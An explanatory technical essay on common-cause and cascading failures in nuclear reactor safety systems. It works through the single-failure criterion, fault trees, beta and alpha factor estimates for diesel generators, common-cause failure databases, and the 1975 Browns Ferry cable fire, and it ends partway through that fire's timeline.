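# Common-cause and cascading failures in safety-critical systems, studied through nuclear accidents

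## Safety systems, redundancy and linked failures

A safety-critical system, such as a nuclear reactor, an aircraft's flight controls or a chemical plant, is one whose failure can kill people or do serious damage. Designers protect these systems largely through redundancy, which means installing more equipment than a task needs so that the task still gets done when some of it fails. Redundancy works well against failures that affect one piece of equipment at a time, but much less well against linked failures, where one cause disables several pieces together (a common-cause failure) or one failure causes the next (a cascading failure).

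The nuclear industry has led the study of linked failures, according to Rausand and Lundteigen in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lectures from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. They date the first guideline on modelling common-cause failures to a US reactor safety study of 1975. Reactors are also an unusually demanding case because operators can stop one within seconds, but it will keep producing heat.

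### Heat after shutdown

A reactor makes heat by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. Control rods pushed into the core stop fission, but the fragments of atoms that have already split are radioactive and keep producing heat no matter what (Touran, 2011). Engineers call this decay heat. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts it at roughly 7% of the reactor's previous power immediately after shutdown, about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. After that it falls much more slowly.

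A reactor that was producing 1,000 megawatts of heat still produces 70 megawatts at shutdown, about 20 an hour later and about 10 the next day. Ten megawatts can boil away about 16 tonnes of water an hour. If nothing replaces that water, the level drops until the fuel is uncovered and overheats. The metal tubes around the fuel then fail and release radioactive material.

Reactor safety depends on three functions: stopping the chain reaction, removing heat, and containing radioactive material. *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion* (Basic and Vrbanic, 2015) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, defines a "safety system" by much the same functions. Stopping the reaction takes seconds, and most designs do it without outside power. Removing heat usually takes machinery that must run for days and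 relies on a good deal of other equipment.

### Two trains and what they need

A simplified example is an emergency cooling system that injects water into the reactor when normal cooling is lost. It has two trains, A and B. A train is a complete set of equipment that can perform the function alone, so the plant has one more than it needs.

When sensors detect a falling water level, a control circuit starts train A by opening the valves between a water tank, the pump and the reactor, and connecting the pump's motor to switchboard A. The grid normally powers that switchboard. If the grid fails, another signal starts diesel generator A, which takes over within seconds, while a battery powers the control circuits. The pump and the diesel engine heat up as they run, so both need cooling water. A separate pump supplies it, also powered from switchboard A.

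When the grid is down, the diesel generator powers the cooling-water pump, which in turn cools the generator's engine. This loop works because the engine can run for a short while before it overheats, but it makes the train harder to understand than a list of its parts would suggest.

Electric power, cooling water and control signals are support systems, which other systems need in order to work. They do not put water into the reactor themselves, but losing any one of them can stop the train. The US design criteria in eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the government's online text of its main reactor rules, therefore require a design that lets the plant test the whole emergency cooling sequence, including the switch to emergency power and the operation of the cooling-water system.

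Train B has its own copy of all this equipment, but the trains are not fully separate. Both depend on the same grid. US rules require two physically independent circuits between the grid and the plant but allow the circuits to share a switchyard. Suppose also that this plant's two cooling-water pumps draw from the same river intake.

### The single-failure criterion

The traditional standard for sufficient redundancy is the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to do its job despite any single failure. The version in the eCFR covers both active components, which have to move or switch (a pump, a breaker), and passive ones such as pipes. An emergency cooling system must meet the criterion on grid power alone and again on the plant's own power alone, each time with one further failure. So the designer in the example has to show that train B can keep the reactor cool when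 the grid is down and diesel generator A fails to start.

When an analyst assumes that a single component fails, the system must usually withstand other failures at the same time. Basic and Vrbanic list these as every failure that the single failure causes, every failure that tests could not have revealed, and every failure that causes the accident or results from it.

The criterion still has large gaps. It contains no probabilities, so a pump that fails on one demand in ten satisfies it as well as a pump that fails on one in a thousand. It also fits poorly with maintenance, because a single failure in train B leaves no working train while train A is being serviced. Plants deal with this through separate limits on how long equipment may stay out of service.

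The single-failure criterion also has a gap for passive structures such as the river intake. The US criteria still list single failures of passive components in fluid systems among the matters not yet "suitably defined". Under the IAEA's version, a designer may leave out a passive failure after showing, with a high level of confidence, that it is very unlikely and that the accident would not impair the component.

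The most important gap concerns shared causes. Read literally, the US definition covers a fire that burns both pumps, because it counts several failures from one occurrence as a single failure. Basic and Vrbanic nevertheless name fire, flood and human intervention as common causes that can defeat a system's ability to survive a single failure. The gap remains because an analyst can only trace the consequences of an occurrence that somebody has thought of. A manufacturing flaw in both pumps, for example, is easy to miss when the method is to fail one component and check that the other still works. As of June 2026, the introduction to the US criteria still lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in protection and reactivity control systems as an unresolved issue.

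The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has begun to rely less on the single-failure criterion. In March 2026 it announced an optional licensing route called Part 53, which NRC (2026) describes as giving more flexibility on the basis of risk analyses. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*, a think tank's summary, calls it a departure from the criterion. eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements* for Part 53 instead require a probabilistic risk assessment (a calculation of accident frequencies from models of how failures combine) or another systematic evaluation of risk. A further proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let applicants under the older rules deviate from the general design criteria without seeking an exemption. If these changes become established, safety will depend more on whether the risk calculations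 handle linked failures properly.

### How failures link

Two failures are independent when the first makes the second no more and no less likely. In general,

P(A and B fail) = P(B fails) × P(A fails, given that B has failed).

In an example with invented figures, each of two trains fails on one demand in 100. If their failures are independent, both trains fail on one demand in 10,000. If train A instead fails in one out of every ten cases in which train B fails, both fail on one demand in 1,000. That is ten times as often, even though each train still fails on one demand in 100. Testing one train at a time would not show the difference.

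**Common-cause failure** is the failure of two or more components, at or near the same time, from one shared cause. For example, a technician might misread a procedure and set the overload protection too low on two pumps, causing both motors to cut out soon after starting. Rausand and Lundteigen divide such an event into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is the shared property that lets the cause reach more than one component. In this example, the root cause is the misreading, and the coupling factors are the shared procedure and technician. Other coupling factors include the same design, software or room.

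The phrase "at or near the same time" needs careful interpretation for emergency equipment, which mostly stands idle. A sudden shock such as a lightning strike may disable both pumps at once, while corrosion from damp air may disable one in March and the other in April. If nobody tests the pumps in between, the plant will unknowingly have no working pump by the end of April.

**Common-mode failure** is the failure of several components in the same way, such as two pumps that both fail to start. These failures usually have one cause, but a corroded contact in pump A and a loose wire in pump B would produce the same result by coincidence. A common cause can also produce different failure modes, as when floodwater short-circuits the motor in train A and jams a valve in train B. Usage of the terms varies. Rausand and Lundteigen treat common-mode failures as a subcategory of common-cause failures,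 and note that even "common-cause failure" has no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis.

A **cascading failure** is a sequence in which each failure causes the next. For example, a pipe bursts in the room that houses train A, water runs under the door, and the motor of pump B shorts out. Train B fails because train A failed. A river flood that enters both rooms does much the same damage, but it disables each train directly. One definition quoted by Rausand and Lundteigen excludes cascades by requiring that common-cause failures be "first-in-line", each coming directly from the shared cause. The distinction matters when choosing protection, because a watertight door between the rooms stops the burst pipe's water but does little about a river that comes in from outside.

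**Failure of a shared support system** removes something both trains need. For example, if ice blocks the river intake, the cooling water stops and both pumps overheat. The pumps have no fault beforehand, so inspecting them would not reveal the problem.

### Station blackout

The best-known case of lost support is station blackout, in which a plant loses all alternating-current power, from the grid and from its emergency generators. In the example, the grid goes down, the plant's own turbine stops, and both diesel generators fail. The pumps then cannot move any water, even if every pump and valve in the two cooling trains is intact.

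Under the definition in the eCFR, the batteries still work, and converters can draw limited alternating current from them. Operators may therefore have working instruments for a time after they lose the large electric pumps. Some plants also have a pump driven by steam from the reactor.

The single-failure test does not cover a blackout of this kind, because it assumes the loss of the grid and only one more failure, while a blackout requires the loss of the grid and every emergency generator. The NRC describes its blackout rule as one of several requirements it added beyond the original design events after operating experience showed the risk. A plant may meet the rule with an additional power source. Under the regulations, this source must have "minimum potential for common mode failure" with the grid supply and the emergency generators, so another diesel generator of the same make in the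 same basement would be a poor choice.

### Fault trees and event trees

To work out how often such combinations occur, analysts draw two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts with an unwanted outcome and works backwards to the failures that could produce it. For the two-train system, a small one looks like this:

- No water reaches the reactor. This takes both of the following (AND):
  - Train A delivers nothing. Any one of these is enough (OR):
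    - pump A fails on its own
    - switchboard A is dead, because the grid is down AND diesel generator A has failed
    - ice blocks the river intake
    - a common cause disables both pumps
  - Train B delivers nothing. Any one of these is enough (OR):
    - pump B fails on its own
    - switchboard B is dead, because the grid is down AND diesel generator B has failed
    - ice blocks the river intake
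    - a common cause disables both pumps

The analyst then looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that lead to the outcome at the top. Failure of both pump A and pump B is one. Loss of the grid and both diesel generators, the station blackout, is another. The blocked intake appears under both trains, so it forms a cut set by itself, as does the common cause. Single-event sets tend to dominate the result because their probability is not multiplied by the probabilities of other failures. They also limit how much extra equipment can help. A third train would make it much rarer for all the pumps to fail independently, but it would not protect against the ice if it drew from the same river intake.

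The analyst knows about the intake and can model it explicitly in the tree, with its own estimated probability. IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) recommends doing this as far as practical for shared equipment, physical interactions and human actions. The common-cause event covers the dependencies that seem significant but are not explicit in the model, and analysts estimate its probability with statistical common-cause models.

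Moving a mechanism from the leftover category into the explicit one takes detailed knowledge of the plant. The IAEA's example is the Surry nuclear plant in the United States, whose auxiliary feedwater system had three trains, two with electric pumps and one with a pump driven by a steam turbine. The turbine-driven pump protected against a loss of electricity, but analysts found that all three could still fail together through steam binding, in which steam collects inside a pump built to move liquid. They gave steam binding a separate term in the fault tree and then had to exclude the same events from the leftover category. The IAEA warns against both omitting a dependency and counting it twice, and asks analysts to define exactly where each component ends and its support systems begin.

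An event tree runs in the opposite direction, from an initial disturbance forward through a series of yes-or-no questions. If the grid fails, for example, the first question is whether the reactor shuts down, and the second is whether at least one cooling train delivers water. If both answers are yes, the plant is safe. If the reactor shuts down but no train delivers water, the branch ends in core damage, meaning severe damage to the reactor's fuel. Fault trees supply the probability of each answer. Real event trees include many more questions, such as whether operators restore power in time.

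The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the branches that end in core damage. It gives the expected number of such accidents per year of a reactor's operation. With the invented figures used earlier and a grid failure once in 20 years, this one sequence would lead to core damage about once in 200,000 years if the trains were independent, but once in 20,000 years if they were linked. The IAEA's 1992 guide reports that most of the risk assessments completed in the years before it had found that common-cause failures contributed significantly to core damage frequency.

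## Calculating and measuring common-cause failure

The fault tree for the two-train cooling system had the entry "a common cause disables both pumps", which covers every shared cause that the analyst has not modelled separately. The analyst needs a probability for that entry, but no single plant has had enough common-cause failures to estimate it. Analysts therefore pool records from many plants and use a statistical model to separate failures that affect one component from those that affect several.

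Emergency diesel generators are a convenient example. US reactors typically have two, three or four available, and each has the same simple task of starting when the grid fails. If none starts, the plant is usually in a station blackout.

### The product rule and the beta factor

*Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) gives 0.00222, or about one failure in 450 attempts, as a representative probability that a generator fails to start. If generators failed independently, each extra one would make total failure about 450 times rarer. The chance of losing all of them would be about 5 in a million with two generators, 1 in 90 million with three and 1 in 40 billion with four. Such small probabilities are hard to believe because generators often share a manufacturer, a fuel supplier and a maintenance crew.

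The simplest correction is the beta-factor model. It splits a component's failure probability Q into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every component in the group, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that affect that component alone. For m generators of which one is enough,

P(all fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]^m.

Idaho National Laboratory maintains the US database of common-cause failures for the NRC. Its *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives a β of 0.00828 for failure to start in a pair of generators. The common-cause term βQ is then 18 in a million, however many generators the plant has. The independent term is about 5 in a million for two generators and almost nothing for three. A third generator therefore lowers the total from 23 to 18 in a million, and a fourth makes no visible difference.

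Assuming that a shared cause disables every generator is reasonable for a flood that fills every generator room. It is too pessimistic for a cause that tends to disable only some of them, such as a bad batch of parts that the plant has fitted to two of its four generators. Estimating how much a third or fourth train adds to reliability requires a model that counts partial failures separately from total ones.

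### Alpha factors

The alpha-factor model sorts failure events by the number of components they disable. For a group of m components,

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m),

where n_k is the number of events in which exactly k components fail from the same cause. In an invented record of 200 failure events in groups of three generators, 194 might involve one generator, four might involve two, and two might involve all three. The alpha factors would then be 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. This model and the Multiple Greek Letter model, described below, are both more than 30 years old and still dominate nuclear risk assessment, according to Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*.

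An alpha factor is a share of events, so the analyst still has to combine it with a failure probability. When a plant staggers its tests, the formula is

Q_k = α_k × Q_t / C(m − 1, k − 1).

Q_t is the total probability that a component fails, and Q_k is the probability that a particular set of k components fails together. C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of such sets that each component belongs to. In a group of three, generator A belongs to two pairs (A with B, and A with C), so the formula divides the pair term by two. Only one set contains all three generators, so the probability of losing the whole group to a common cause is α_m × Q_t.

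In staggered testing, a plant tests its generators on different dates and promptly checks the others if one fails. This affects the formula because it gives the plant more chances to find a shared failure. Suppose a plant tests each of two generators 100 times. Whatever the schedule, it has 200 chances to find a generator that has failed on its own. It also has 200 chances to find a shared failure if it tests the generators on alternate dates, but only 100 if it always tests them together. One shared failure in the record therefore implies roughly twice the probability of shared failure if the plant tested the generators together.

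US operating rules require plants to check the remaining generator within 24 hours of finding one inoperable, as Degonish points out, so the formula for staggered testing suits diesel generators. For other equipment, it is often unclear which formula to use because the event data do not show how the plant ran its tests. Degonish varied only the assumptions about testing and obtained common-cause failure probabilities for a pair of generators ranging from 13 to 32 in a million.

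### The diesel generators worked through

The table below combines Degonish's failure probability of 0.00222 with the fail-to-start alpha factors in Ma and Kvarfordt. The last three columns show how many times per million demands every generator in a group would fail to start. The beta-factor column uses the value for a pair for the larger groups as well.

| Generators | Alpha factor for losing all | Common cause, alpha-factor model | Common cause, beta-factor model | If failures were independent |
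|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00828 | 18 | 18 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 0.00268 | 5.9 | 18 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.00120 | 2.7 | 18 | 0.000024 |

With two generators, a common cause is nearly four times as likely as a coincidence to disable both. With three, it is more than 500 times as likely to disable them all, and with four, about 110,000 times. Combinations of common-cause and chance failures add very little. In a group of three, for example, a common-cause failure of two generators coincides with a chance failure of the third only about 0.03 times per million demands.

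Adding the common-cause and independent terms gives about 23 total failures per million demands for two generators, 6 for three and 2.7 for four. The third generator cuts the risk by a factor of about four and the fourth by a little over two. Under the product rule, each would cut it by a factor of 450.

The same figures fit the conditional form of the product rule. If one generator in a pair has failed to start, the chance that the other has failed too is about 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 450 if nothing is known about the first.

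Generators must also keep running after they start. Ma and Kvarfordt put the alpha factor for a pair failing while running at 0.0138, two-thirds higher than for failing to start. A whole emergency power system also needs switchgear, batteries and other support, and sometimes a generator is out of service for maintenance when the grid fails. In *System Study*, Ma (2025) ran the NRC's risk models for 93 US reactors with these factors included. The average probability that emergency power fails at the start was 924 in a million at plants that need one source out of two, 391 at plants that need one out of three, and 256 at plants that need one out of four or more. The three groups of plants also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an extra generator, but it suggests that the benefit in a real plant is even smaller than in the table.

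### Greek letters and shocks

The Multiple Greek Letter model expresses much the same information as a chain of conditional probabilities. Take a group of four generators, one of which has failed to start. Using Ma and Kvarfordt's values:

- The chance that the cause has also disabled at least one other generator is β = 0.00723.
- If it has, the chance that it has disabled at least two others is γ = 0.478.
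- If it has disabled at least two others, the chance that it has disabled all three is δ = 0.348.

Multiplying the three gives 0.0012, the same as the alpha factor for losing all four. The beta-factor model is the special case in which γ and δ both equal 1, so any cause that disables a second generator disables all of them. Alpha factors have the practical advantage that analysts can calculate them directly from counts of events.

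Shock models begin with the cause instead. In the best-known version, the binomial failure rate model, shocks such as voltage surges or bursts of vibration hit the group at some rate, and each component has the same probability p of failing in a given shock. The chance that a shock disables exactly k out of m components is

C(m, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(m − k).

If p is 0.5, a shock disables both of two generators a quarter of the time and all of four one time in 16. A separate rate covers "lethal" shocks, which disable everything. An analyst can use one value of p to apply experience from plants with two generators to plants with four. But the model assumes that a shock disables each machine independently of the others, and real causes do not work that way. A wrong setting in a maintenance procedure may affect every generator that the crew has serviced and none of the rest.

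### How one event becomes an estimate

The three alpha factors in the diesel table are based on Ma and Kvarfordt's data for 2006 to 2020, which contain about 153 independent failures to start and only one common-cause failure. Everything else in the estimates comes from the method used to calculate them.

Staff at Idaho National Laboratory identify common-cause events from plants' reports to the NRC and an industry database of equipment failures. They record one when a single cause makes at least two components in the same system at the same plant fail or deteriorate, close enough together in time that the system might not perform its task. The cause must also lie within the components' boundary, so two pumps that stop because their shared switchboard has lost power do not count.

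Many of these events are partial. In one case from Degonish's list, a plant had five generators and one failed while running. The other four had not failed, but the analysts found that the same problem had affected them and gave each a degradation value of 0.1. The calculation treats this as a 10% chance that each would also have failed. The probability that the first generator fails alone is then 0.9⁴, or 0.656. The probability that exactly two fail is 0.292, three 0.049, four 0.004 and all five 0.0001. Analysts add these probabilities, called an impact vector, to the data as fractions of events. This incident therefore counts as about a third of a common-cause failure, the total probability that two or more generators fail.

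The 0.1 is a judgement, as are two similar numbers that analysts assign for how close together in time the failures occurred and how sure they are that the failures shared a cause. Different analysts could reasonably choose other values, and those choices affect the estimate when it is based on only a handful of events.

Analysts then adapt each event to other group sizes. Moving to a smaller group takes only arithmetic. If two of three generators failed, a pair picked at random from the three would contain both failed machines one time in three and one failed machine two times in three. The event therefore counts as a third of a double failure in the data for pairs.

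Applying an event to a larger group requires an assumption about how the extra machines would have behaved. The single diesel start event happened at a plant with two generators. Both failed, and the analysts attributed the failures to an inadequate procedure. To use the event for a plant with four generators, they had to decide how many of the two hypothetical extra generators would also have failed. The published vectors correspond to a 50% chance of failure for each. The event therefore counts in the four-generator data as a quarter of a double failure, half of a triple failure and a quarter of a failure of all four.

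Earlier guidance recommended 85%, which the laboratory abandoned in 2003 as very conservative. With everything else unchanged, using 85% would double the four-generator alpha factor from 0.0012 to 0.0024. Treating the event as a lethal shock, one that would have disabled all the generators however many there were, would raise the factor to 0.0031. An inadequate procedure could plausibly affect every generator at a plant, so the lower figure is not obviously right.

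Finally, the analysts combine the data with a prior, a starting estimate drawn from wider experience. They use Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising an estimate as evidence arrives. The general prior for a pair of components pools many kinds of equipment and has an average of 0.0205. It carries about as much weight as 23 earlier failure events, of which 0.469 were common-cause. Adding the diesel data gives

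α_2 = (0.469 + 1) / (23 + 153 + 1) ≈ 0.0083.

The result would have been about 0.0027 without the one shared failure and about 0.014 with a second. One event more or fewer therefore changes the result by a factor of about 1.7 to 3.

Ma and Kvarfordt publish ranges that show some of this uncertainty. Their 90% interval is 0.0009 to 0.022 for a pair of generators and 0.000004 to 0.0047 for all four, where the upper end is about 1,200 times the lower. Neither range includes uncertainty about the 50% assumption. The prior also draws on experience from 1997 to 2015, which overlaps with the 2006–2020 data, so the two are not fully independent.

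Even at the bottom of the range for four generators, the common-cause term is more than 300 times the independent one, so the broad conclusion still holds. But the data cannot support fine comparisons, such as a claim that one plant's four generators are 30% more reliable than another's.

### Fewer events and weaker estimates

Common-cause failures at US plants have fallen roughly tenfold, by Ma and Kvarfordt's counts. The fall is also roughly tenfold for "complete" events, in which every component in the group failed at about the same time from a clearly shared cause.

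| Period | All common-cause events per year | Complete events per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 32.8 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

Having so few common-cause failures is good for safety but makes their probabilities harder to estimate. The US nuclear industry had only 13 events between 2017 and 2020 across all types of equipment. Even fewer can be used to estimate alpha factors, because the laboratory excludes events in which a valve's or instrument's setting drifted outside its permitted limits. These made up about a third of the events from 2006 to 2020.

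For some equipment, the published figure comes almost entirely from the prior. Only five US reactors have two or more turbine-driven pumps in their auxiliary feedwater systems, which supply water to the steam generators when the normal supply stops. Those pumps had no common-cause failures between 2006 and 2020 and no independent failures to start, so their alpha factor for failure to start is 0.0205, the same as the general prior, which reflects experience with other equipment.

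Ma and colleagues, who include NRC staff, call the shrinking number of events one of the biggest problems for future estimates and suggest that the field may need a new method. The laboratory uses a moving 15-year window, so older events drop out as new data arrive. Its next update will cover 2011 to 2025. The laboratory planned to publish it in 2026 but does not appear to have done so by early December.

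That update could change the diesel figures considerably without any change at the plants. Judging by its record number, the one shared failure to start happened in 2009, which is outside the new window. If no similar event occurred between 2021 and 2025 and the number of independent failures stays about the same, the alpha factor for a pair would fall to roughly a third of its present value under the existing prior.

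The prior will change too. Alpha factors differ greatly between types of equipment, so the laboratory has developed separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and everything else. This is an improvement, because a generator has little in common with a strainer, which is a mesh that filters river water. Ma and colleagues report that the new priors lower the final estimates for generators and pumps by about 10% to 70% and roughly double those for strainers. The values in the diesel table are therefore probably somewhat too high.

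### The dispute over causal alpha factors

Ordinary alpha factors average over every kind of cause. This suits a general risk assessment, which has to allow for whatever may go wrong, better than it suits the NRC's assessments of particular incidents. When a plant's mistake disables a generator, the agency grades the mistake partly by how much it raised the risk of an accident, which depends on the chance that the same problem would have disabled the other generator. Companies objected that the calculation included causes that had played no part. If damp had stopped the generator, they argued, the assessment should not include the chance of a shared design error.

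Researchers for the NRC responded with the causal alpha-factor method. It divides failures into five groups by cause (component, design, environment, human and other) and calculates a separate alpha factor within each:

α_k,i = n_k,i / n_t,i,

where n_k,i is the number of events from cause i that disabled exactly k components, and n_t,i is the number of all failure events from cause i. Weighting each group by its share of all failures gives back the ordinary alpha factor, so the two methods agree on average.

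The differences between causes can be large. For electric pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give an average alpha factor of 0.0107 for a pair. The factor is 0.0152 for design causes, 0.0194 for human causes and 0.0347 for environmental causes. Failures that begin inside a component, such as wear, are less likely to be shared. If these numbers are right, an assessment that uses the average understates the danger from an environmental problem by a factor of about three.

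*Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines whether they are right. The three work for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, and the reactor maker Westinghouse. They accept that credible figures for each cause would be useful but doubt that the database can supply them.

One reason is that the database allows only one cause per event. The NRC's own guidance gives the example of a pump that fails because of high humidity. The humidity came from a steam leak and reached the pump's controls because a maintenance crew had not sealed the cabinet properly. The failure could be classed as environmental because of the humidity, or as human because of the poorly sealed cabinet. With the pump figures above, the choice of cause changes the alpha factor from 0.0347 to 0.0194.

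The records are also inconsistent with each other. The database has an entry for each common-cause event and separate entries for the individual failures within it. In one case, Wishart and colleagues found that the event was recorded as an installation error, which belongs to the design group, while both of its individual failures were recorded as inadequate procedures, which belong to the human group.

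The database holds only two common-cause events of unknown cause, but about 438 independent failures of unknown cause. This is most likely because analysts look harder for a cause when several components have failed together, or have more detailed reports to work from. The imbalance makes the alpha factor for unknown causes misleadingly low. It probably also makes the alpha factors for known causes too high, because many of the 438 independent failures belong in those groups, where they would have enlarged the denominator.

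Splitting a small data set five ways also leaves very little data in each part. Analysts measure the spread of an estimate with its error factor, commonly the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. Wishart and colleagues found an error factor above 20 in about a quarter of the causal estimates and above 10,000 in about 5%. They regard estimates with an error factor above 20 as effectively undetermined and would remove them from the published tables, leaving analysts to consult experts where they need a number. A single best estimate with an error factor of 10,000 gives a false impression of knowledge. Expert opinion would not necessarily be more accurate, but readers would at least know where the number came from.

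Their most important objection concerns extreme environmental stress, such as a surge of debris that clogs a plant's water intake. Between 2006 and 2020 the database recorded 21 common-cause events of this kind and about 64 independent failures, which gives an alpha factor for a pair of 0.219, more than ten times the general prior of 0.0205. Wishart and colleagues do not dispute that such failures are usually shared, but they object to treating them as random failures that might follow any disturbance at the plant, because the debris both causes the disturbance and disables the equipment. They want analysts to model a debris surge as they would a flood or a fire, with its own frequency and consequences.

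This argument is persuasive, and it applies beyond the causal method. The largest ordinary alpha factor in Ma and Kvarfordt's tables, 0.153, is for the moving screens that keep debris out of the intakes. Treating these failures as random spreads the risk evenly over the year, which overstates it on calm days and understates it on the day of a storm, when the plant is most likely to need the equipment. The IAEA also advised analysts in 1992 to model known dependencies explicitly. But Wishart and colleagues acknowledge that explicit models may need further research, and if analysts deleted these events from the data before such models existed, the calculation would omit a real risk.

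By July 2026 the two sides had come fairly close on the causal method. Ma and colleagues still say that it could describe individual incidents better, but they concede that its categories often fail to match the mistakes being assessed and that it mixes data from dissimilar equipment. They recommend the new equipment-specific values for both incident assessments and general risk models, and they plan no further research on causal factors for now. With so few events, the data can support a division by equipment or by cause, but hardly both. Equipment type is easier to establish than cause, which is often open to interpretation.

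### International records

One way to address the shortage is to pool data across countries. Several countries set up the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange in 1994, and it now has nine members under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that these countries operate 202 reactors, about 48% of the world's total. By 2026 the database contained 2,197 events.

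Only 173 of those events were complete failures of a whole group. In another 267, at least two components failed completely, but not all of them did. In the remaining 80% or so, components had deteriorated without failing, or at most one had failed completely. These milder events are useful warnings, but estimating probabilities from them takes the same kind of judgement as choosing the 0.1 values in the five-generator case.

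The database also records how long each group of components was observed, so event frequencies can be calculated. Across all equipment, a group had about one event per 100 years of observation. Diesel generators had 394 events in 7,259 group-years, or about one every 18 years, and 36 complete failures, or about one every 200 years. Their event rate was about five times the average. A high rate is not surprising for complicated machines that have to start from cold, though the definition of an event may also capture diesel problems more readily than problems with simpler equipment.

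Digital control equipment has the most striking record, with ten events in only 59 group-years, five of them complete. That is far too little observation time to estimate a reliable rate, and Chatri and colleagues say the project will focus on qualitative lessons from these events for now.

A larger database does not always give better estimates. Countries differ in their designs, maintenance and regulations, and a minor defect that one country requires plants to report may go unreported in another. Analysts also have to check that "a diesel generator" covers the same parts in the database as in their own model. In trial calculations for diesels and pumps, Chatri and colleagues discarded some data that did not apply and found significant differences between groups of plants in some of the rest. Their central estimates were still similar to other published values, which is some evidence that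 they are roughly the right size.

Both databases are weaker on links between equipment that is usually treated separately. The US data cover one reactor at a time, although some sites have several reactors whose generators can support each other. Applying single-reactor values across a whole site may exaggerate the risk, because equipment at different reactors probably has less in common. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* gives this as one reason, among others, that estimates may be too high, and Idaho National Laboratory plans a small study of the question.

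An alpha factor describes a group of similar components that an analyst has chosen in advance, so it cannot represent a cause that disables different types of equipment together, such as a generator and a pump. The international database has nine such events. Chatri and colleagues expect that including them could change risk results substantially, because one cause may disable several safety functions.

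### Limits on reliability claims

The smallest calculated probabilities are also the least certain, so a regulator may refuse to accept a very low figure whatever the model produces. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation states in its safety assessment principles that the claimed probability of common-cause failure should generally be no lower than one failure in 100,000 demands. It considers this the best figure that data and analysis can support for a simple system. For complex or novel systems, it may expect a figure ten or a hundred times higher.

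The limit of one in 100,000 is 10 in a million. The calculated total for two diesel generators, 23 in a million, is above the limit and would not change. The totals for three and four generators, 6 and 2.7 in a million, are below it, so a designer would normally have to use 10 in a million for both. Adding the fourth generator would then not improve the calculated figure, as in the beta-factor model.

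A fixed limit like this is crude because it ignores how well a particular plant separates and maintains its generators. It is still easy to defend, because the four-generator figure depends on one event at a two-generator plant and a guess about how two more generators would have behaved. A designer who needs a lower figure has to provide a second system that works differently and show that the two systems do not share a weakness.

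## How shared design, maintenance and location disable redundant equipment

Alpha factors don't show how a fault gets from one component to the next, so analysts also have to identify the coupling factors. The IAEA advises them to look for similar designs, the same manufacturer, the same location or environment, and the same testing and maintenance procedures. It also warns that components of different designs may still contain identical parts.

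Real events seldom fit a single category. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a fire disabled redundant equipment because the cables ran close together, but the losses were much worse because the designers had misclassified some of the wiring.

### Location: the Browns Ferry fire

Browns Ferry has three boiling-water reactors. On 22 March 1975, Units 1 and 2 were running at full power and Unit 3 was under construction. Units 1 and 2 shared a control room. Cables from it ran through the cable spreading room below, then into the Unit 1 reactor building through wall openings sealed with polyurethane foam.

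The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), kept the air pressure in the reactor building slightly lower than outside to keep any airborne radioactivity in. Workers checked the seals by holding a candle next to them to see if it flickered. As NRC's *Knowledge Base for Post-Fire Safe-Shutdown Analysis* describes, this time the draught pulled the flame into the foam and set it alight. The draught then fanned the fire into the cable trays on the other side of the wall. The main fire area was only about 12 metres by 6, but the fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them safety-related.

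Each reactor's safety equipment had two electrical divisions, roughly equivalent to trains, and either one was enough to keep the reactor safe. NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Division of Operating Reactors* (1976) traced the most serious loss of both divisions to indicator lamps. Cables ran from the control circuits of important switchboards to lamps that showed whether breakers were open or closed. The designers relied on a resistor in each lamp circuit to isolate it from the controls, so they classed the lamp cables as belonging to neither division and let cables from both divisions share trays.

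When the insulation burned off, the cables shorted together. Current flowed backwards through a lamp circuit at the boards that powered Unit 1's safety equipment and kept energising the coil that opens a breaker. Routine tests could not have revealed this weakness, because every lamp, pump and valve worked normally while the insulation was sound.

Besides the problem with the lamp cables, some cables of one division ran in metal conduits close to open trays, and the conduits did not protect them for long enough. Other cables shared a tray, which violated the plant's own separation criteria.

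NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* gives the sequence for Unit 1:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:20 pm | The fire starts. |
| About 12:40 pm | Controls and instruments for emergency cooling begin to behave strangely. |
| 12:51 pm | An operator shuts down the reactor. |
| 12:54 pm | Switchboards that supply cooling systems lose power. |
| About 1:00 pm | Valves in the main steam lines close, which also cuts off the steam that drives the main feedwater pumps. |
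| 1:20 pm | Operators open relief valves to lower the reactor's pressure. |
| About 6:00 pm | The relief valves close after losing their air supply, and pressure rises again. |
| 9:50 pm | Operators regain control of the relief valves. |
| Next morning | Normal shutdown cooling resumes. |

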